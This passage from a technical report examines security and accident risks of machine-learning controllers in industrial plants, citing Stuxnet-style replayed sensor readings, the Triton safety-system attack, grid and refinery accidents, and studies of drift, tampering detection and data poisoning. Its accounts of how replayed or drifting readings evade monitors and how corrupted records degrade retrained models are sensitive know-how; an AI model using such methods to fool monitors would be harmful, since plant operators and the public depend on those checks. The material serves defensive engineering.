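Such readings would defeat a common safeguard for learned controllers. A monitor for distribution shift raises an alarm when inputs stop resembling the training data, but a recording of normal operation resembles it closely. A check for exact repetition might catch a recording played in a very simple loop. A better safeguard is a measurement that doesn't pass through the same PLC, such as a separate pressure gauge. If the historian also stored the false readings and developers later trained on the archive, the model would learn from data that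 showed normal operation while machines were breaking.

Reports by international inspectors suggest that Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 and early 2010. Some would have failed anyway, and Iran has never published a full account. No barrier inside the control system is known to have stopped the attack. Staff replaced machines, and enrichment continued.

### A compromised safety system

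In the 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, intruders used an engineering workstation to reach the plant's safety controllers. They tried to install software that would have let them change the safety logic while the controllers appeared to work normally.

The plant shut down in June and again in August. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said in 2019 that the first shutdown had been attributed to a mechanical fault. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. In August, a check between redundant processors in the safety controllers failed, and the controllers brought the plant to a safe state. Investigators then found the malicious software. The check that stopped the attack was built to catch internal faults, and its designers may never have considered such an attack.

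Nobody has published evidence of what the intruders planned to do next. If they had disabled the safety functions without causing a shutdown, operators might not have noticed until a dangerous condition arose. In the earlier example, the learned controller lets the water reach the trip level once a year. With the trip disabled, the tank would overflow about once a year instead of once in 200 years, even if the attacker did nothing more.

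A physical switch on the Saudi controllers had been left in the position that allows programming. With the switch in the run position, the intruders could not have changed the logic remotely. In 2026, the FBI and EPA advised water utilities to keep such switches in the run position except during updates. This is easy for a safety controller whose logic rarely changes but much less convenient for a learned controller that needs a new model every day, which is another reason to run the two on separate hardware.

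### Learned controllers in the incident record

None of these attacks appears to have involved a learned controller. They include some of the best-known attacks on industrial plants but are only part of the public record, so they don't rule out that an attacker has deceived a learned controller in service. They do show how similar methods would affect such a controller.

| What the attacker changed | Where | Effect on a learned controller that chooses setpoints |
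|---|---|---|
| PLC passwords and addresses | US water systems | Readings stop, and new setpoints don't arrive |
| Operators' displays | US sites in the Iranian-affiliated campaign | Operators judge its actions against false data |
| PLC logic that enforces limits | US sites in the same campaign | A bad setpoint reaches the equipment |
| Sensor readings | Natanz | It receives normal readings from an abnormal process |
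| Safety controllers | Saudi petrochemical plant | Its mistakes may no longer trigger a shutdown |

Only the false sensor readings would exploit the model itself. The other methods work equally well against a plant with conventional control, and most are easier. An attacker who can stop a pump through an exposed PLC has little reason to study how a neural network responds to small errors in its inputs. Learned controllers may be absent from these incidents because attackers have easier options and few such controllers are in service, so their absence is not good evidence that they can withstand false inputs.

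Some attacks will also be missing from the public record. Suppose that a deception becomes public only if staff notice that something is wrong, someone recognises it as deliberate, enough evidence survives, and the owner agrees to publication. If each of these has an even chance and they are independent, one deception in 16 becomes public. The probability that n deceptions leave no public trace is then

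(15/16)ⁿ,

which stays above 5% until n reaches 47. The even chances are invented, and the true figures could be higher or lower. But an empty record would be compatible with dozens of successful deceptions, as well as with none.

The attack on the smaller Polish plant nearly went unrecorded at two of these points, because staff didn't recognise it and most of the device logs were gone. The public account appeared more than seven months after the event. CERT Polska concludes that organisations should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record contrasts this recommendation with the more limited duties in the EU's NIS2 cyber security law. Some published cases contain very little detail. The German steel-mill attack, for example, is known mainly from a short passage in a government report, which doesn't name the mill.

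A learned controller would make an investigation harder. Suppose a water tank overflows after the model chooses a high setpoint. Investigators would need the exact version of the model and the readings it received to check whether it makes the same choice again. They would also need an independent record of the true water level to tell whether the model had responded sensibly to a false reading or badly to a true one. Even if they proved the reading was false, they couldn't rule out a broken sensor unless network logs or the sensor itself showed tampering.

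Owners who keep the logs recommended in the joint guidance of December 2025 should store them where an intruder in the control network can't erase them, and should record in them at least one measurement that the model doesn't use. Staff who need to restore an older model quickly should first save a copy of the one that was running, because restoring could otherwise destroy evidence, as it did with the Polish PLCs.

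## Accidents in which automation met unfamiliar conditions

Equipment can produce false readings without an attacker, and conventional automation has acted on them with serious results. These accidents are useful evidence about learned controllers, whose public record is short. An engineer writes a fixed rule for certain conditions, such as a particular liquid in a tower or a grid with few solar farms. If those conditions change, the rule can work exactly as written and still give the wrong command. A learned controller can misgeneralise in much the same way, except that its rule comes from training.

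A learned controller would probably be harder to diagnose and repair than the conventional automation involved in these accidents. An engineer can usually read a fixed rule, find the setting that caused an accident and change it, but can't read a neural network this way. Retraining the network to fix one fault may also change its behaviour elsewhere. Accidents with conventional automation don't indicate how often learned controllers will fail.

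### Solar farms and a frequency that never occurred

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California caused 15 electrical faults on high-voltage transmission lines. Protection equipment cleared each fault normally, in about a twentieth of a second. But after the fault at 11:45, solar farms over a wide area cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, even though the fault had not disconnected any of them from the grid. The official account is the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid.

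The largest part of the loss, about 700 megawatts, came from a false measurement. Solar farms use inverters to turn the panels' direct current into alternating current that matches the grid's 60 hertz. Some inverters calculated that the frequency had fallen below 57 hertz, although it never fell below 59.867 hertz, and their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds.

Frequency is the rate at which the phase of the voltage wave advances, and a fault can make the phase jump. If it jumps back by Δφ degrees during a measurement lasting T seconds, the apparent fall in frequency is

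Δf = Δφ / (360 × T).

When frequency is measured over 10 milliseconds, a phase jump of about 11 degrees looks like a fall of 3 hertz, from 60 to 57. Real inverters use more elaborate calculations, but they can make the same error when they measure over a very short time.

Another 450 megawatts or so was lost because the voltage really did drop, and the inverters were set to stop supplying current whenever voltage was more than 10% from normal. They took about two minutes to return to full output. In STPA's terms, these inverters had a correct process model but a control rule that didn't suit the grid, whereas the first group had a wrong process model.

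That rule had made sense for small generators. Many manufacturers took their default settings from a standard for generators of less than 10 megawatts on local distribution networks. One of the main concerns on those networks was that a generator would keep a disconnected section live, so engineers wanted it to shut down promptly. By 2017, large solar farms sometimes supplied 47% of the demand in California's main grid area, and a simultaneous shutdown had become dangerous. NERC found in simulations that a single transmission fault could lower the voltage enough to affect about 7,200 megawatts of inverters.

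Manufacturers had also misread a newer standard that specified the frequencies at which a generator must stay connected. They thought it required an instant shutdown at any other frequency, whereas NERC thought it should only permit a shutdown. Testing an inverter against the manufacturer's specification would not have revealed this, because the specification contained the same mistake.

The manufacturer agreed with the grid operator to make its inverters wait before disconnecting, five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency, so that a brief false reading would not trip them. Both delays are much longer than the 11:45 fault, which lasted 42 milliseconds. NERC also recommended that inverters pausing their output for abnormal voltage start restoring that output within five seconds.

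Changing the pause itself was much harder, even though engineers understood the rule. One manufacturer said that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, and others had dismantled the labs where they certified older models. Engineers can read a rule like this, which is an advantage over a neural network, but they may still be unable to correct it in the field.

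### The same family of failures in Texas

Once they knew what to look for, the Californian grid companies identified eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. On 9 May 2021, a fault at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas, led to the loss of about 1,100 megawatts of solar output. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Report* (2021) describes it as the first widespread solar reduction of this kind observed in the state.

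The causes at Odessa varied from one solar farm to another. Some inverters shut down because they could no longer track the grid's voltage wave, and others because they measured too high a voltage. A longer delay on the frequency setting would have prevented little of the lost generation. NERC called for a broader standard that would require generators to stay connected and keep supporting the grid through a disturbance, rather than one that mainly limited their protection settings.

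Similar losses continued. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, published by WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, covers four of them between March and June 2024. The one on 25 March removed 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power, nearly as much as the largest loss during the Blue Cut fire, and protection equipment had again cleared the initial faults normally. There were more solar farms by then, so the new losses don't show that the earlier corrections failed, but they do show that correcting one bad setting left others undiscovered until the next fault. Developers who retrain a learned controller on each bad case they find could have the same problem.

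### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33, which affected more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators investigated. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the panel's chairs came from grid companies that the blackout had not affected. Its members, however, included staff of the Spanish and Portuguese operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting weaknesses, with no single root cause. Most of them concerned voltage control.

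Operators keep voltage down partly by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Generators can absorb it, and so can large coils called shunt reactors. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power Q in a fixed ratio to the useful power P they produced:

Q = kP.

Suppose that k, the ratio of reactive power absorbed to power output, is 0.2. If plants reduce their output by 500 megawatts, they also absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power, and the voltage rises. The equation has no voltage term, so the plants did not respond to the rise they had helped to cause. The ratio is invented, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in roughly the last minute before the blackout.

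During the previous half hour, power had twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. They had disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them manually. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the operators didn't have time to connect the rest.

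Protection systems then disconnected substations and generators where voltage rose too high, to prevent damage to equipment. Each disconnection further reduced the grid's capacity to absorb reactive power, which raised the voltage elsewhere and triggered more disconnections. Three waves removed 355, 727 and 928 megawatts between 12:32:57 and 12:33:18, or about 2,000 megawatts in 21 seconds.

The emergency schemes acted last. They switch off some customers when the frequency falls, because a falling frequency usually means that demand exceeds generation. Power Magazine reports that the panel found these schemes worked as required in both countries. But their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, and this collapse came from excessive voltage. Switching off customers also leaves transmission lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage further.

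A safety function can therefore meet its specification and still fail to protect against the hazard that occurs. A learned controller's fallback could fail in the same way. For example, if engineers design the tank's fallback to prevent overflow, it may close the inlet valve when it detects a fault, which is the wrong response if the tank is running empty during a fire.

Unfamiliar conditions explain only part of what went wrong. Some generators had wrong settings. They disconnected at voltages below the limits in the rules, or disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Other generators followed the rules, but the rules left almost no margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with an operating limit of 420 in Portugal, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their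 age.

The event was also less surprising than its description as the first of its kind suggests. The panel noted that its causes were strongly similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that high voltage had repeatedly disconnected both generators and customers in Spain before the blackout. EPRI, an American research institute, worked under contract to Iberdrola and Endesa, which generate power in Spain, and used some data that they supplied. Both companies have an interest in an account that emphasises the grid operator's part in the collapse. However, EPRI and the panel agree that the grid relied too much on manual switching. EPRI counted more than 100 manual actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout.

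The panel therefore recommends more automation, including automatic control of shunt reactors and generators that respond directly to voltage. Its simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This is a reasonable case for faster control, but not specifically for learned control. A model trained on years of ordinary Spanish operation would have seen few examples, if any, of runaway voltage. The simulated voltage controller that Chung and Zhang trained against false readings acts once an hour, whereas the Iberian grid collapsed less than 90 seconds after its last minor disturbances.

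### A level reading that fell while a tower filled

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a 52-metre distillation tower had overfilled it with flammable liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the liquid level the operators saw with a later reconstruction of the true level.

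| Time | Level reading | Height implied by the reading | Actual height of liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The instrument covered only a short span near the bottom of the tower. It measured the upward push of the liquid on a submerged metal body, which depends on the liquid's density as well as its depth. Once liquid covered the body completely, additional depth made no difference, and the reading depended on density alone:

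reading = 100% × (density ÷ 0.705),

where density is relative to water. Heating made the liquid expand, and its density fell to about 0.55. The formula then gives 78%, which is what the display showed 16 minutes before the explosion. The operators saw a normal level that was slowly falling, while the tower was nearly full.

The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process and held a different liquid. Nobody had updated it, and the technicians who calibrated the instrument did not normally receive it. Before the Moerdijk explosion, people had similarly relied on tests of an earlier catalyst. A learned controller trained while the tower held its old liquid would have the same weakness, but no data sheet would record the density it depended on.

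Several independent checks had also failed. A separate high-level alarm did not sound because its parts were worn and misaligned. The sight glass, which staff could have used to see the liquid, had been too dirty to use for years. Supervisors knew the level instrument needed repair and planned to fix it after the start-up.

Automatic control might have prevented the accident, even with the false reading. The start-up procedure called for a controller to hold the level at a reading of 50%. Since the reading was well above this, the controller would probably have opened the outlet and drained the tower. But operators were used to the level dropping sharply during start-ups, so they ran it high and kept the outlet closed for most of the morning. This start-up went differently from those they had experienced, and an operator who overrides a learned controller may also be relying on experience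 that doesn't fit the current conditions.

Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out could have exposed the error, since the difference is the rate at which the mass of liquid inside changes. Feed had been entering since 9:51, and no heavy product left the bottom until 12:59, yet the level reading fell throughout. The operator's screen made this comparison harder because it showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. Engineers could build the same check into a monitor for a learned controller, but it requires flow meters that are more reliable than the level instrument.

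### A frozen gauge and a missing padlock

In December of the same year, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites, describes a failure very similar to the water-tank example. At 03:05 the tank's level gauge froze while petrol continued to flow in. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37, and the vapour cloud it formed exploded shortly after 06:00. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

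A separate high-level switch should have closed the inlet. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the supplier had not made this clear. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. A joint review should catch this kind of error by asking what each part does for both safety and security.

The gauge and the switch at Buncefield failed without unusual physical conditions, so the accident is weaker evidence than Texas City about rules that stop working outside their design conditions. It is better evidence about warning signs, because the gauge had stuck intermittently since August and staff had dealt with each occurrence without finding the cause. A monitor that only compares inputs with training data could miss a gauge frozen at a normal level, just as it could miss the recorded readings at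 Natanz.

### Fluoride in a village water supply

Accidental control failures in water treatment can poison people. In 1992, too much fluoride entered one of two public water systems in the village of Hooper Bay, Alaska. *Acute Fluoride Poisoning from a Public Water System* (Gessner et al., 1994) estimated that 296 people fell ill, one of whom died. A water sample contained 150 milligrams of fluoride per litre, compared with a federal limit of 4.

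The investigators blamed an unreliable control system, a route that let concentrated fluoride into the well, and a failure to monitor fluoride levels and respond when they were high. This accident fits the pattern less well than the others because the controls were already unreliable. It is mainly relevant to the barriers around a controller. Replacing the dosing controls with a learned model would have left the route into the well open, while a reliable fluoride measurement that stopped the dosing pump would have helped with either kind of control.

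### Whether accident records would identify a learned model

Investigators explained the Blue Cut and Texas City failures by testing the equipment involved. Inverter manufacturers played recordings of the fault into their machines, and one inverter model calculated a frequency close to 57 hertz. CSB investigators tested the refinery's level instrument in three liquids of different densities. Similar tests might reproduce a learned controller's bad decision, but investigators would have no equivalent of a frequency setting or a data sheet to explain it.

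Records of conventional failures already have gaps. The system that measured California's solar losses took readings only about every four seconds, and NERC warns that it may have understated some losses and missed other events. In Spain, another 208 megawatts of small wind and solar units reduced their output or disconnected in the last minute for reasons that remain unknown. Grid operators could not monitor most rooftop systems, so the panel relied on data from inverter manufacturers. It recommends a permanent arrangement for sharing data, so that legal negotiations don't delay the next investigation.

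A learned model would be easy to overlook in such records. Suppose an advisory model recommends too high a level for the water tank and an operator enters it. The historian will show a change made by the operator, and the accident report may call it human error. If the model writes the setpoint itself through a shared account, investigators may not be able to tell its changes from those of staff. In either case the PLC would carry out the setpoint correctly, so tests of the PLC and the valve would find nothing wrong. The joint guidance of December 2025 recommends a distinct identity for AI components, which would help accident investigators as much as security teams.

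Searching a database does not solve this problem. The public AI Incident Database draws largely on news coverage, and early reports of a plant accident rarely mention which software determined a setpoint. Regulators' reports contain far more technical detail, but a search for "machine learning" will find only cases where an investigator knew a model was present and thought it worth mentioning. As with attacks, a low count would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

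Of the deployments described earlier, the Darmstadt heating trial has the clearest published shortfall on real equipment. The shortfall is public because researchers compared the learned controller with the rules it replaced. An owner who had switched controllers without making this comparison might have noticed some cool radiators and attributed them to a boiler fault.

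## How accidental and adversarial failures compound

At the Saudi petrochemical plant, somebody left a switch in its programming position, which let intruders reach the safety logic. In Poland, a configuration error connected a wind farm to a heating plant, and an attacker used that connection. Both were compound failures, in which accidental and adversarial failures make each other more likely, worse or harder to detect. The mistakes would not have caused a loss on their own, but the attacks could not have worked as they did without them.

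A learned controller adds more ways for accidental and adversarial failures to combine, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In real plants, a single event has disabled both a controller and its safeguard. Experiments show that ordinary drift can hide tampering and that corrupted records can degrade a model retrained on them. The idea that an attack could push a plant into states its model was not trained on is still mostly theoretical, although experiments support parts of it.

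### An attack that leads to unfamiliar conditions

Suppose an intruder locks staff out of the PLC, and the tank drains to 30 centimetres before the staff regain control. If the learned controller was never trained on water levels below one metre, there is still a danger after the intruder is gone. The controller has to refill the tank from a level at which nobody has tested it, and it might open the valve so far that pressure drops in the rest of the town.

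False readings can have the same effect more gradually. A wrong reading leads to a wrong action, which changes the plant and therefore the next reading. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that adversarial disturbances compound along this sequence, unlike in supervised learning, where each prediction is independent of the others.

Experiments support each half of the argument separately. In the wind-farm study, false readings led one controller to command turbine angles that would probably have broken a real machine. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) reports that policies often fail when a system behaves differently from the one they trained on, and that neither domain randomisation nor existing adversarial training fully solves this. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole sequence,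 from the attack to the controller's failure to recover, on an industrial process.

An owner can avoid much of this danger by restarting the plant under conventional control after an attack and switching the learned controller back on only when the readings are back in the range it trained on.

### Whether the two sensitivities share a cause

If the same weakness made models sensitive to both natural and deliberate disturbances, training against an attacker could also protect them from distribution shift. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) made an early case for this. It treated simulator errors as extra forces on the system, like those an opponent might apply, and trained simulated robots against a learned opponent. The robots then performed better under conditions that differed from training, and even when no opponent was present. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial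 Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the same benefit of this approach when friction or mass changes.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious features, cues that accompany the right answer in training but don't determine it. For the tank, the hour of the night is a spurious feature, while the measured outflow is a relevant one. An intruder may be able to falsify the outflow reading but not the clock, so a controller trained against false readings might learn to rely on the clock. It would then resist tampering better but be more likely to refill on schedule while firefighters were drawing water.

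Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious correlations can improve resistance to attack if they still hold in use, so relying on them can't be the whole explanation for adversarial weakness. In reinforcement learning, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) identifies changes that are more natural than a tailored attack but still badly disrupt policies. It also reports that ordinary training produced more robust policies than the leading adversarial training methods.

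In more recent theoretical work, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identify conditions under which the trade-off may reverse. They analysed a simple classifier with one genuine cue and one spurious cue, and checked the mathematics on synthetic data. When the spurious cue is right only moderately often, training against errors with a separate limit on each input reduces reliance on it. When the spurious cue is nearly always right, this training still reduces reliance on it if the genuine cue is easy enough to learn. Plant records may well resemble the second case, since a town's demand falls almost every night, but a controller is much more complicated than this classifier.

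The best recent evidence that accidental and adversarial failures partly share a cause comes from image recognition. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones on 50,000 unaltered photographs. With one common network design, 4.3% of the images were recognised only by the adversarially trained classifier, and another 10% only by the ordinary one. The paper argues that fragile, fine-grained patterns, which attacks are known to exploit, misled the ordinary classifier with no attacker present. After fine detail was filtered out, the ordinary classifier recognised about 32% of the images that only the adversarially trained one had recognised before.

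The 32% is less impressive than it sounds because the ordinary classifier had got all of these images wrong, so any change could only help. The same filter also made it misclassify about 15% of the images that both versions had recognised. Zhang and colleagues found that cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the misled group but added a similar number of others.

Whether one remedy works for both problems matters more to a plant owner than where the weakness comes from. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison, covering 17 robust-learning methods and 273 combinations of disturbance type and strength, mostly on simulated robots. On average the robust methods did better than ordinary ones, but both got much worse as disturbances grew. Methods did not reliably do best against the disturbances they were designed to resist.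 A controller's success against false readings is therefore weak evidence that it will cope with a worn pump, and vice versa.

### Drift that hides tampering

Suppose a monitor compares a tank's depth reading with the depth it calculates from inflow and outflow, and raises an alarm when the two differ by 5 centimetres. After a year, wear in the flow meters produces a difference of 6 centimetres on ordinary days, and staff who are tired of false alarms raise the limit to 15. Some false readings that would once have set off the alarm now look like wear, although nobody has attacked the monitor.

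Drift can also change what a reading means. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which deals with attacks in network traffic, distinguishes data drift, where familiar behaviours become more or less frequent, from concept drift, where the behaviours themselves change. Concept drift can make a detector wrong even if the data look the same overall. On the tank, a sharp fall in depth at six in the morning might once have meant a burst main but now mean only that a new factory has started its shift.

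People have mistaken attacks for ordinary problems. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant blamed contractors, and the first Saudi shutdown was attributed to a mechanical fault. However, none of the attacks described earlier went unnoticed because of sensor drift.

### Telling drift from tampering

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set safe operating bounds that can reveal drift in an AI model, changes to the model that affect safety, or security risks. It makes sense to use the same bounds for every alarm, because a nearly overflowing tank is dangerous whatever the cause. But the response depends on the cause, since drift calls for a technician to recalibrate the system, while tampering calls for cutting network connections and preserving evidence.

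The most detailed test of whether software can tell accidental failures from attacks is *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026), which simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments. The study checked the readings against physical relations, such as the rule that the flows from the wells must add up to the flow in their shared pipe. A classifier then attributed each anomaly to a fault, the weather or an attack.

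The software detected every attack at the main simulated site, in a median of 1.7 hours, but correctly identified only 42% of them as attacks when the alarm sounded and 73% six hours later. Drift was among the hardest causes to recognise. In periods when a sensor had drifted noticeably, the classifier attributed the problem to a fault only 48% of the time. Some of this confusion was unavoidable, because a slowly falsified reading from one sensor looked much like drift in the simulation, as it might in a real plant.

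Attacks are also much rarer in a real plant than in the test, where they were nearly as common as faults. The classifier mistook about 16% of the periods with a fault for attacks. If it mistook the same share of whole faults, a plant with 100 faults for every attack would get about 16 false reports of an attack for each real one, even if the classifier never missed an attack.

Under costs that the researchers chose, acting immediately on the classifier's best guess cost about twice as much as treating every alarm as an attack. Sending doubtful cases to an analyst cost less than either, and waiting six hours before deciding cost the least. But the comparison assigned no cost to delay. Aljumaily and colleagues calculate that waiting stops being worthwhile once each extra hour of an attack adds roughly 0.4 to 0.8% of the cost of missing it. For a tank that could overflow within the hour, delay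 costs far more than that, so operators should make the tank safe first and investigate the cause afterwards.

Distribution shift also affected the detector. When the team moved it unchanged to a simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments, false alarms rose from about one every five weeks to one every two days, and the software attributed every alarm to an attack. Refitting the physical relations to 60 records of normal operation at the new site solved most of the problem. In a working plant, someone would first have to confirm that those records came from normal operation.

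Other methods add evidence that the readings alone lack. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) places one detector at the controller and another at the plant. It proves that plant faults and falsified signals affect the two detectors differently, and supports the method with simulations. The proof concerns a mathematical model of a control loop, so its practical value depends on how well the model describes the plant.

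*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines physical measurements with network logs from systems of small, distributed energy sources. The researchers tested their partly manual method on five case studies, one of which covers a false classification. Logs would help most in cases like the smaller Polish heating plant, but most of that plant's device logs were gone by the time investigators arrived.

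Published detectors can sometimes distinguish drift from tampering, mostly in simulation. The best-documented one does so more reliably after several hours than at the first alarm. An attacker who understands a detector can make the two even harder to distinguish.

### Retraining on corrupted records

Drift gives owners a reason to retrain, and CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend continuously refining models with new OT data. The same guidance warns of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning", which is harder to avoid when models are continuously retrained. If false readings reach the historian unnoticed, as they might have at Natanz, retraining on them could let a week-long attack affect the controller for months.

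No public incident shows this happening to a learned controller, but experiments show the damage corrupted records can do. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 attack detectors to recognize normal operation, using data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They then added attack records to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts equal to between 1% and 10% of it. The added records could represent an intruder's tampering or a clerical error, such as a mislabelled attack log.

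The F1 score is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. Adding 1% attack records to the training data cut the F1 score of the best detector, a recurrent neural network, from 0.88 to 0.44. Three others that judge a reading by its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from about 0.85 or more to between 0.31 and 0.40. Principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical method, started at 0.81 and lost at most 0.05, even with 10% contamination. A team that chose its detector on clean data would have picked one of the four whose scores fell sharply.

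A detector that was robust to contamination wasn't always good at detecting attacks. One of the most stable detectors missed 42% of the attack records even when trained on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues kept the data for setting alarm thresholds clean, which an owner with a corrupted historian might be unable to do, so contamination could do more damage in practice than in their tests.

Adding small random errors to the normal records had little effect. This result is weak evidence about drift, because a drifting sensor errs in the same direction day after day. The experiment also tested detectors rather than controllers, although *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* showed that altered records can make a newly designed controller unstable.

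*METANOIA* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector for ordinary computers, identifies a circular problem with filtering out bad records before retraining. Software that could reliably tell which records were malicious would already have solved the detection problem, and without that ability it may retrain on the attack. Owners can partly avoid this problem by checking records against a measurement that the model never uses. They can also keep an old dataset that they trust, but it will describe the plant less accurately as the plant drifts, and somebody then has to decide which newer records are clean.

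### Losing the controller and its safeguard together

In the Natanz attack, the same false readings misled the operators and the system that protected the centrifuges. In the Buncefield accident, three alarms depended on the gauge that froze. In each case a single cause defeated several layers of protection, though none of those layers was a learned model.

Engineers who multiply the failure probabilities of a controller and its safeguard are assuming that the two fail independently. The correct rule is

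P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where A is a dangerous command from the controller and B is a failure of the trip. Multiplication gave the earlier figure of one overflow in 200 years, for one dangerous command a year and a trip that fails once in 200 demands. Now suppose that half of the dangerous commands come from a bad depth reading and that the trip uses the same sensor. The trip fails in all of those cases, and the tank overflows about once in two years.

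Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a shared cause into a root cause, such as a calibration error, and a coupling factor, which exposes several items to that root cause. Their coupling factors include shared software, procedures and maintenance staff. A learned controller and its monitor could also share training records, a simulator or a supplier.

#### The beta factor

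Functional safety has a standard way to allow for this, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Let λ be the rate at which one channel of a safety function, such as one of two valves, fails dangerously without anyone noticing. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of these failures that strike all the redundant channels together, so

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

If either of two valves can stop the flow, and staff test both at intervals of τ, the average probability that neither works when needed is roughly

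P ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

The first term covers separate failures of the two valves, and the second covers shared failures. The second term is divided by 2 because an unnoticed failure lasts half the test interval on average.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives an example with λ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests and β = 10%. The first term is then about 0.00009 and the second about 0.00092. The association uses a fuller formula that also counts repair time and gets 0.00105, or about one failure in 950 demands. Shared causes account for roughly nine-tenths of this failure probability.

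One such valve fails about once in 109 demands. Squaring that probability gives one in nearly 12,000 for the pair, which understates the probability that both fail by a factor of about twelve. Squaring would understate it slightly even if β were zero, because both valves are most likely to have failed just before a test, which makes their failures overlap more than the yearly averages imply.

The error can change a plant's safety rating. In the example, the complete function, including sensors and logic, fails about once in 777 demands, which is within SIL 2. If the engineers had ignored shared causes of failure in just the valves, they would have calculated a result in the SIL 3 range.

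Even for ordinary equipment, β is uncertain. The checklist in IEC 61508 gives values from 1 to 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11 to 20%, compared with 5 to 7% in an industry handbook published two years earlier. The results varied widely between installations, and some installations had no shared failures for certain types of equipment.

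#### Why attackers don't fit the formula

*A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology* explains that engineers can estimate β from failure counts collected over years. This works if the causes of failure stay much the same. But an intruder, unlike corrosion, may wait until a backup valve is out for repair, and may try something else if the first attempt fails. An attacker who adapts in this way doesn't cause failures at a fixed rate, so a β based on past accidental failures can't cover attacks.

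Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, modelled protection software with two redundant channels. Synchronised attacks on both channels could make the system more than ten times less reliable than independent attacks on each. The result depended heavily on what the model assumed about the attacker, so engineers can't treat the factor of ten as a constant.

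Analysts don't yet have a sound basis for giving a learned controller and a learned monitor their own β. Nobody has years of failure counts for such pairs, and their failures depend on their inputs, not on a steady rate of wear. Some evidence suggests that they could share weaknesses, however. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), a disturbance calculated from an ordinary policy for one video game cut the performance of adversarially trained policies for two other games by 55% and 66%. If weaknesses can carry over between games and training methods, an owner shouldn't assume that a second neural network is an independent check on the first. A physical calculation with its own sensor has less in common with the controller.

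### How hazard analysis and zoning record the links

Because STPA starts from commands and IEC 62443 from assets and threats, they record different parts of a compound failure.

| Link | Hazard analysis | Zones and conduits |
|---|---|---|
| An attack leads to unfamiliar states | Records commands that are dangerous in those states, with an attacker as a possible cause | Records the intruder's route, but not what the controller does afterwards |
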